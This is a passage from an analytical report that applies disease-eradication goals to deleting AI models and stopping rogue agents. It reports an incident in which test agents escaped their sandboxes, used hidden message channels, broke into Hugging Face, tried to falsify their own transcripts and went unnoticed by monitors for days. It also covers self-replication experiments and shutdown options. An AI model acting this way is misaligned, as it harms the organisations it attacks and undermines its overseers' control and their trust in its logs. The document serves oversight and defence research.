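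On 12 June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also covered the company's own foreign employees. The order did not demand a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company did so late that evening.

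Microsoft had also acted within hours when it deleted WizardLM-2. Anthropic's shutdown worked because its customers had only used the models over a network, so they had no weights to repost. The government has not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), so outsiders can't compare its exact terms with what the company did.

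| Legal measure | What it covers | Closest Dahlem goal |
|---|---|---|
| FTC deletion orders | Models that a named company derived from certain data | Extinction, mainly within that company |
| Withdrawal under the EU AI Act | Further supply in the EU | Control |
| Recall under the EU AI Act | Systems that deployers already have | Elimination of infection in the EU |
| Full shutdown under SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training and running copies that the developer controls | None, because it leaves out uncontrolled copies |
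| American directive of June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Control |

### Can a company prove that it deleted a model?

After the OkCupid settlement, Clarifai said it had deleted about three million of the site's photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026. Both this article and Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) rely on the company's account, which there is no particular reason to doubt. But Clarifai had received the photos 12 years earlier, and a certificate can cover only the copies that its current staff know about.

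A company can prove a good deal about a file on its list by recording the file's hash, letting an inspector watch technicians wipe the disk, and handing over the server's logs. These steps don't rule out other copies, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Similarly, the WHO staff who watched CDC destroy the forgotten smallpox vials could not know whether another storage room held more.

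Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one unlisted copy exists, and that it is equally likely to be inside or outside the company. She then searches every machine the company owns, with a method that never misses, and finds nothing. This rules out the 10 per cent chance of a copy inside. The chance of a copy outside is now

10/(10 + 80) ≈ 11 per cent

and searching the company again will not lower it.

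Computer scientists have made progress on the easier task of proving that a single machine has been erased. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a *proof of secure erasure*. An inspector sends a device enough random data to fill all its memory, then asks for a short code that the device can calculate only if it has kept all of the data. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite whatever it held before. A server with 8 terabytes of storage would need 8 terabytes of random data. The proof fails if the server has a disk the inspector doesn't know about, or can send its files to another machine during the test.

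Encryption is more practical than hunting for every file. A company can encrypt every copy from the start and later destroy the key, which NIST accepts as a way of erasing data from storage devices. This makes all the encrypted copies useless, including any that people have forgotten. But the key is tiny and easy to copy, and a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run them. The company would still have to show that nobody had saved the key or the decrypted weights.

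A stronger guarantee is possible for data stored in quantum states. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a way to encrypt a message in such states so that the recipient can prove they deleted it. The method works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Model weights are ordinary digital data, which anyone with access can copy perfectly.

### Would extinction be final?

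Laboratories could destroy their rinderpest samples and keep the genome sequence as a record. Nobody can do this with a model, because a complete record of the weights is itself a copy of the model. Once the last copy is gone, the exact weights are very unlikely to return. A developer could repeat the training with the same data and code but would normally get different weights, because training starts from random values and small rounding differences add up.

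The new model could still do much the same things, and it might not have to come from the same developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a company deleted today's most capable closed model, people could expect to download something comparable about four months later. Deleting an open model might delay access even less, because several others may already be about as good.

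Distillation can help competitors catch up faster. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, obtained through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes Anthropic's claim that competitors can acquire abilities this way "in a fraction of the time". It also notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's data without permission.

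In September, American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Deleting a model would stop anyone from collecting new outputs, but not from training on outputs they had already saved.

In the earlier illustration, eradicating a disease saved 90 million dollars a year for ever, which was worth 3 billion dollars at a discount rate of 3 per cent. If deleting a dangerous model prevented 90 million dollars of harm a year, but an equivalent appeared after four months, the benefit would be only 30 million dollars, a hundredth as much.

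Four months could still be valuable if people used them to fix the software the model was good at attacking. The estimate is an average over many abilities, and an ability that came from rare or secret data, such as unpublished laboratory results, might take much longer to reappear. Deletion makes the most sense for a model with such an ability, if nobody outside the company has a copy.

### Reasons to keep old weights

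In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It said that some users miss particular models when they are retired, and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and the company hoped that a less final form of retirement would reduce the problem. It was also unsure whether models have interests that deserve some consideration. The promise rules out extinction for these models but not eradication.

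Old weights can also serve as evidence. If someone claims that a retired model gave dangerous medical advice, investigators can ask a stored copy the same questions. Mistaken deletion is also hard to correct. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, less than three weeks after the government's order. If the order had required the company to delete the weights, it would have had to retrain the model.

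Supporters of open models make a broader case for letting many people keep copies. In a July 2026 letter reported by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit released weights. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, safeguards on some closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. Several signatories sell or release AI products and so have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the Hugging Face case is a good example of the need they describe.

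The main argument against keeping a stored copy is that someone could steal it. For most models this risk falls quickly, because a thief gains little from a file once anyone can legally download something as good. The short lag before that happens makes preservation less dangerous, as well as making extinction less useful. But someone whose photo Clarifai used without permission may want the model gone because it was made using her photo, and a better model from another company would not change that.

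## Which goals make sense for running AI agents?

An AI agent can work only while a computer is running its model, so whoever controls that computer can stop it. If a provider stops serving a model, every hosted agent that depends on it stops too, wherever the rest of the agent's software is running. An agent that has its own copy of the model's weights can run on any suitable machine, and people have to find that machine before they can switch it off.

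In July 2026, hosted agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. The agents' models ran on systems that OpenAI controlled, yet it took more than a week to notice and stop them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of their tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

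Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, used it to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The three investigators came from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

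OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the unapproved message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. In this comparison, the disease is the harm to Hugging Face. It makes sense to count a hosted agent as an infection when it has broken its provider's limits and nobody is stopping it, which would include all 1,200. A strict reading of "outside its owner's control" would include none of them, because OpenAI could have stopped any of them at any time. That reading makes less sense because the company didn't know what they were doing.

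The number of agents on the board grew quickly, mostly because OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July and many of the new agents found the messages. This growth resembled an outbreak from a shared source, such as a contaminated well, more than one that spreads from person to person, such as measles.

OpenAI had already cleaned up the package store once. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By 5 July, agents had administrator access to the store and had used it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, built a new one and closed the weaknesses it knew about. The new store went online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. Rebuilding the store removed the old messages but did not change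 the model's learned behaviour. The main model involved had been in training while the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for setting up such channels.

The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI intervened. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Early the next day, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that every run involving the main model's family had stopped. They then found another *checkpoint*, a version of the weights saved during training, and shut it down on 29 July. Although OpenAI had full authority over its own machines, its list of what was running was still incomplete.

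On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting the first model's weights would not have prevented this, because the keys and code would still have been there for another model to use.

On Hugging Face's machines, agents installed a small control program that checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a program contains no weights and does nothing new once agents stop sending commands. Anthropic disclosed that same month that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and that a malicious software package from one of them had run on 15 systems. Victims have to remove software like this, as they would after any break-in, but finding it doesn't mean a copy of the model has escaped.

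### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

Some critics asked OpenAI to prove that no copy of its model was running on someone else's computer, and wanted companies to provide such proof after every escape. Neither report contains such proof. OpenAI describes securing the weights by moving the checkpoints to restricted storage, removing them from their original locations and starting to change the keys. New keys may stop someone who has stolen an old one from opening the files, but they don't affect a copy that has already left OpenAI's systems. OpenAI does not say in its report whether any copy had left.

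Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question either, because they concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

There are good reasons to think the weights stayed where they were. Developers usually run a model on separate machines from the ones where its agents carry out commands, guard the model's machines more closely, and limit how much data can leave them. The weights file would also be very large. Even the compressed 70-billion-weight model described earlier is 48 times bigger than the largest file whose size OpenAI gives in its account of the incident, which was 731 megabytes. OpenAI also has a strong commercial interest in keeping its weights away from competitors.

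But by 19 July the agents had escaped their sandboxes, gained full control of a group of OpenAI's cloud machines, and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the service that stored them. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these secrets could have helped the agents reach the weights.

The records aren't fully reliable either. Some agents tried to alter the transcripts of their own work, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

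Theft of the weights seems unlikely, but the critics' request is still reasonable. OpenAI could show outside investigators complete records of the traffic leaving every machine that held the weights. If agents had no way to alter those records, and the total traffic was smaller than the compressed weights, no complete copy could have left that way. These records would be much stronger evidence than the company's silence, and nobody would have to search the whole internet.

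METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine questions such as whether agents deceived people or colluded, and could take weeks or months. METR also suggests shorter investigations to establish basic facts sooner. It would be sensible for one of those to check whether any model weights got out.

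An agent might outlast a shutdown even without a copy of the model's weights. Its instructions and tools could run on an outside computer and use stolen credentials to keep sending requests to OpenAI's model. OpenAI's report does not describe such a case. The company could stop the agent by cancelling the credentials, but it would first have to identify the agent's requests among those from its many customers.

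### Goals for hosted agents

The table covers the case where one provider holds all the weights. If several companies host the same open model, an agent can move to another company when the first one cuts it off.

| Goal for hosted agents | Can people define it? | Can they reach it? | Can they verify it? | Can they keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes, once someone sets an acceptable level of harm | Yes | Mostly, from the provider's logs and victims' reports | While monitoring continues |
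| Elimination of disease | Yes | Yes, if the provider stops the agents in time | Partly, because a victim may not notice | Until an agent finds a new way to do harm |
| Elimination of infection | Only after deciding which agents count as out of control | Yes, by stopping their runs | Mostly, if the provider knows about every run | Until the provider runs the model again without good enough limits |
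| Eradication | Yes, for a named model and its derivatives | Yes, by retiring the model | Only if the provider can show that no weights left | While someone guards the stored copies |
| Extinction | Yes | Yes, by deleting every copy | For listed copies only | Yes for the exact file, but not for its abilities |

OpenAI's plans are best suited to the goal of control. In a test after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave seven. This is only an illustration, because the attack depended on many agents sharing what they had found, and seven might have achieved very little.

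Stopping hosted agents is easy once someone decides to do it. The decision came late in July because people didn't recognise what they were seeing. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring reads the models' recorded reasoning and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when a test continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. The company is also developing a tool that can stop tests across its systems by type of agent or task, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert.

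OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this estimate, so the monitoring might do less well against something unfamiliar. The planned tools also work only on OpenAI's own systems, so they can't stop a copy that someone is running elsewhere.

A provider could eradicate one of its own models fairly easily. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model from the incident and its derivatives. If no copy has left OpenAI and the company never runs the model again, the model will count as eradicated. But OpenAI has left open running its models again under stricter limits, so for now this is closer to elimination of infection.

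OpenAI would still need its precautions after eradicating that model, because the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July were using a different one. The company could stop monitoring its agents only if every capable model it ran were safe without monitoring.

### Can an agent copy itself?

A provider loses the power to stop an agent if the agent can obtain weights and run them somewhere else. In 2024 METR described a danger it called *rogue replication*, in which agents acquire computing resources and evade shutdown. Researchers have since tested several of the necessary steps.

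In an early demonstration, reported in 2025, a group of Chinese researchers, Pan and colleagues, found that a model called Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of trials. They had given it direct access to the target computer, so it did not have to break in. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a wider range of skills in a set of tests called RepliBench, including obtaining computing power, getting model weights out and keeping a copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but a success rate of only 7 per cent per attempt is enough for that. The institute also scored the skills separately and did not ask the model to combine them from beginning to end.

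*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises both sets of results and adds the step they lacked, a break-in. Researchers at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a second computer and install a complete working copy there, including the weights and the software around them. They counted an attempt as successful only if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Whose weights it copied | Success rate, excluding refusals |
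|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19 per cent) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33 per cent) |
| GPT-5 | Another model's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | Another model's | 12 of 36 (33 per cent) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Another model's | 2 of 36 (6 per cent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Another model's | 29 of 36 (81 per cent) |

Refusals greatly affect some of these figures. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of its 124 tasks, so it produced a working copy in only 7 per cent of all runs. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but gives a poor estimate of how often the model would do it.

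Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, but the researchers gave it Qwen's weights to install because its own were on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had cut it off afterwards, Claude would have stopped, but the Qwen copy would have kept running. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine. A hosted agent can therefore start an agent that no provider controls, without anyone stealing the hosted model.

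The researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In one experiment, an agent running Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different weakness each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment.

These experiments don't measure Rc, the average number of further copies that each copy makes before someone stops it. If an agent makes *a* attempts in that time and each succeeds with probability *s*, then

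Rc = a × s

When the researchers left each copy to launch the next attack itself, about 6 per cent of runs succeeded. At that rate, an agent would need about 17 attempts for Rc to reach 1. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on two successes in 32 runs for one model and one in 16 for another. For the first model, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 20 per cent, which would mean 5 to 50 attempts.

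Real conditions would usually be harder, because each target in the tests had one fairly easy weakness and no defences. In the four-country experiment, each machine also had an expensive processor suited to running AI models, which most web servers lack. If only one vulnerable computer in 100 had such a processor, 17 attempts would mean searching through about 1,700 vulnerable computers. The transfer could also attract attention. A 27-billion-weight model takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so sending it at 100 megabits a second would create 72 minutes of unusual traffic.

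The agents were also following instructions. This matters less if the danger comes from criminals, who could give the same instructions. As evidence about agents acting on their own initiative, the paper cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when given access to a group of computers and put under pressure to keep a service working.

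Developers now give this ability less formal weight, although measured success rates have risen quickly. In 2026 Anthropic dropped it from the abilities that trigger ASL-3, one of its sets of stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays model releases. The evidence is a good reason to keep measuring whether agents could spread outside laboratories, though it does not show that they are doing so.

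### Stored copies and restarts

An uncontrolled agent can also start when a person runs a stored file. Suppose strangers hold 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of being used to start a new uncontrolled agent in any month. That gives an average of five restarts a month. If each running copy starts Rc others before someone stops it, the earlier formula, m/(1 − Rc), gives the total number of running copies that result from a month's restarts.

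| Rc | 1,000 stored copies | 100 stored copies | No stored copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

The last column shows what happens after the running copies have also died out. At an Rc of 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the number of copies would grow until the agents ran short of suitable computers or people found a better way to stop them.

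Stopping agents sooner can greatly reduce the number of copies. If agents start new copies at a steady rate, halving the time each one runs also halves Rc. Reducing Rc from 0.9 to 0.45 would cut the total from 50 copies to about nine, even if people restarted the stored files just as often. A company that detects an intruding agent in one day instead of two therefore also protects other companies.

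Reaching zero is much harder. With 1,000 stored copies, the chance of a month without a restart is only 0.7 per cent. Deleting 900 of them would raise that to 61 per cent, which might lead someone to announce success. But the chance of a whole year without a restart would still be only 0.2 per cent, and it would reach 50 per cent only if no more than 11 copies remained.

These figures assume that each file has the same small chance of being used to start an agent, independently of the others. But most files may go unused while a few people start agents repeatedly, so finding those people could achieve more than deleting hundreds of files. Even so, a period with no running copies would end when someone restarted the model.

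### Removing agents that have spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, considers an extreme case. An AI system has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, and the United States wants to act quickly without waiting for other countries. Vermeer examines three kinds of response and finds that none is likely to be reliable.

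The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power networks on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and many computers might survive because buildings would shield them. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. People would also lose electricity and communications that they might need to fight the AI system.

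Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the internet has too many alternative routes for any one government to close them all. Disabling the parts that look centralised would also achieve less than it might seem. For example, nine of the 12 organisations behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses are American. If they shut down their operations, most lookups would keep working for a while from saved records, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

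A successful shutdown would mainly lower Rc, by making it harder for agents to reach new machines. Copies already running could continue, and stored copies would remain on people's disks. Vermeer therefore says a shutdown would contain the AI system but not eradicate it. People would then have to organise the eradication without the internet.

The third possibility is to release other software against the rogue system. One version would spread widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, and another would search for its copies and remove them. Vermeer considers both speculative and warns that people might lose control of these tools too. Something similar happened with the live polio vaccine, when viruses descended from it caused outbreaks. People would at least need a reliable way to stop any software that spreads by itself.

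Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is more hopeful about what governments could do if they prepared. His plan begins with containment, which means denying the AI system what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Containment succeeds if the system can't operate freely, even if it survives. Neutralisation comes next, and the authorities restore normal service only after that.

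He distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. If many agents are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, an automatic cut-off like those on stock exchanges may be enough, because disconnecting the agents ends the problem. An AI system that is trying to stay in operation would adapt, so he proposes a planned series of stronger measures. In the most extreme, governments would cut power and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. The break-in at Hugging Face was nowhere near this level. Stopping the agents took hours, and regaining control was not "extremely costly" in his sense.

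In the Dahlem terms, containment is a form of control, because it reduces Rc but leaves the stored copies in place. It is hard to know when neutralisation is complete. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that the response should work even when they work badly. That is plausible for starting containment, because officials can act on a suspicion, but much less plausible for ending it. A country can wait a year to confirm that measles has gone because daily life continues in the meantime, but it can't go without electricity for a year while investigators look for hidden files.

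His case for preparation is stronger. Backup systems for food, medicine and power would make a shutdown less harmful, and would also help in a storm or a war. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports similar advice from four exercises in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought that current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. These are opinions about an invented emergency that began with the agents already widespread, so they are little evidence of how likely such a spread is.

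The participants also found they could not choose a response until they knew who was behind the attack. The real incident in July had a mild version of this problem. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

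### Goals for agents that hold their own weights

Once an agent has a copy of its own weights and can run them on unmonitored computers, people trying to stop it are in much the same position as the developer of a leaked model. But the agent could also spread itself to other computers, and perhaps deliberately hide.

| Goal for agents with their own weights | Can people define it? | Can they reach it? | Can they verify it? | Can they keep it? |
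|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes, once someone sets an acceptable level of harm | Probably, if Rc stays below 1 | Partly, because some victims won't know the cause | With continued effort |
| Elimination of disease | Yes | Only for narrow harms | Partly | Until an agent finds a new way to do harm |
| Elimination of infection | Yes, once someone decides which versions count | On one organisation's network, but probably not in a country | On that network, if its monitoring is good | Until an agent arrives from outside or someone restarts a file |
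| Eradication | Only after deciding which versions count | No known way once copies have spread | No | No, while stored copies survive |
| Extinction | Yes, for an exact file | No known way once copies have spread | No | Probably, if anyone ever reached it |

The prospects would be better in the first hours. If an agent had made three copies and investigators had complete records of where it sent them, they could wipe all four machines and have good reason to think no copies were left. This would not work if the agent ran on a model that anyone can download, because other people would still have the same weights.

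After that, Rc would be a better guide to a country's safety than the number of agents found there, as it was for the two imaginary islands with measles. Nobody yet has the case counts needed to estimate Rc for AI agents, so officials would have to judge it from things like how quickly companies install security updates and notice intruders.

Eliminating agents from a single network is more practical, as it is for leaked models. A hospital can do this without knowing how many copies are running elsewhere, but it has to keep checking for as long as there might be any.
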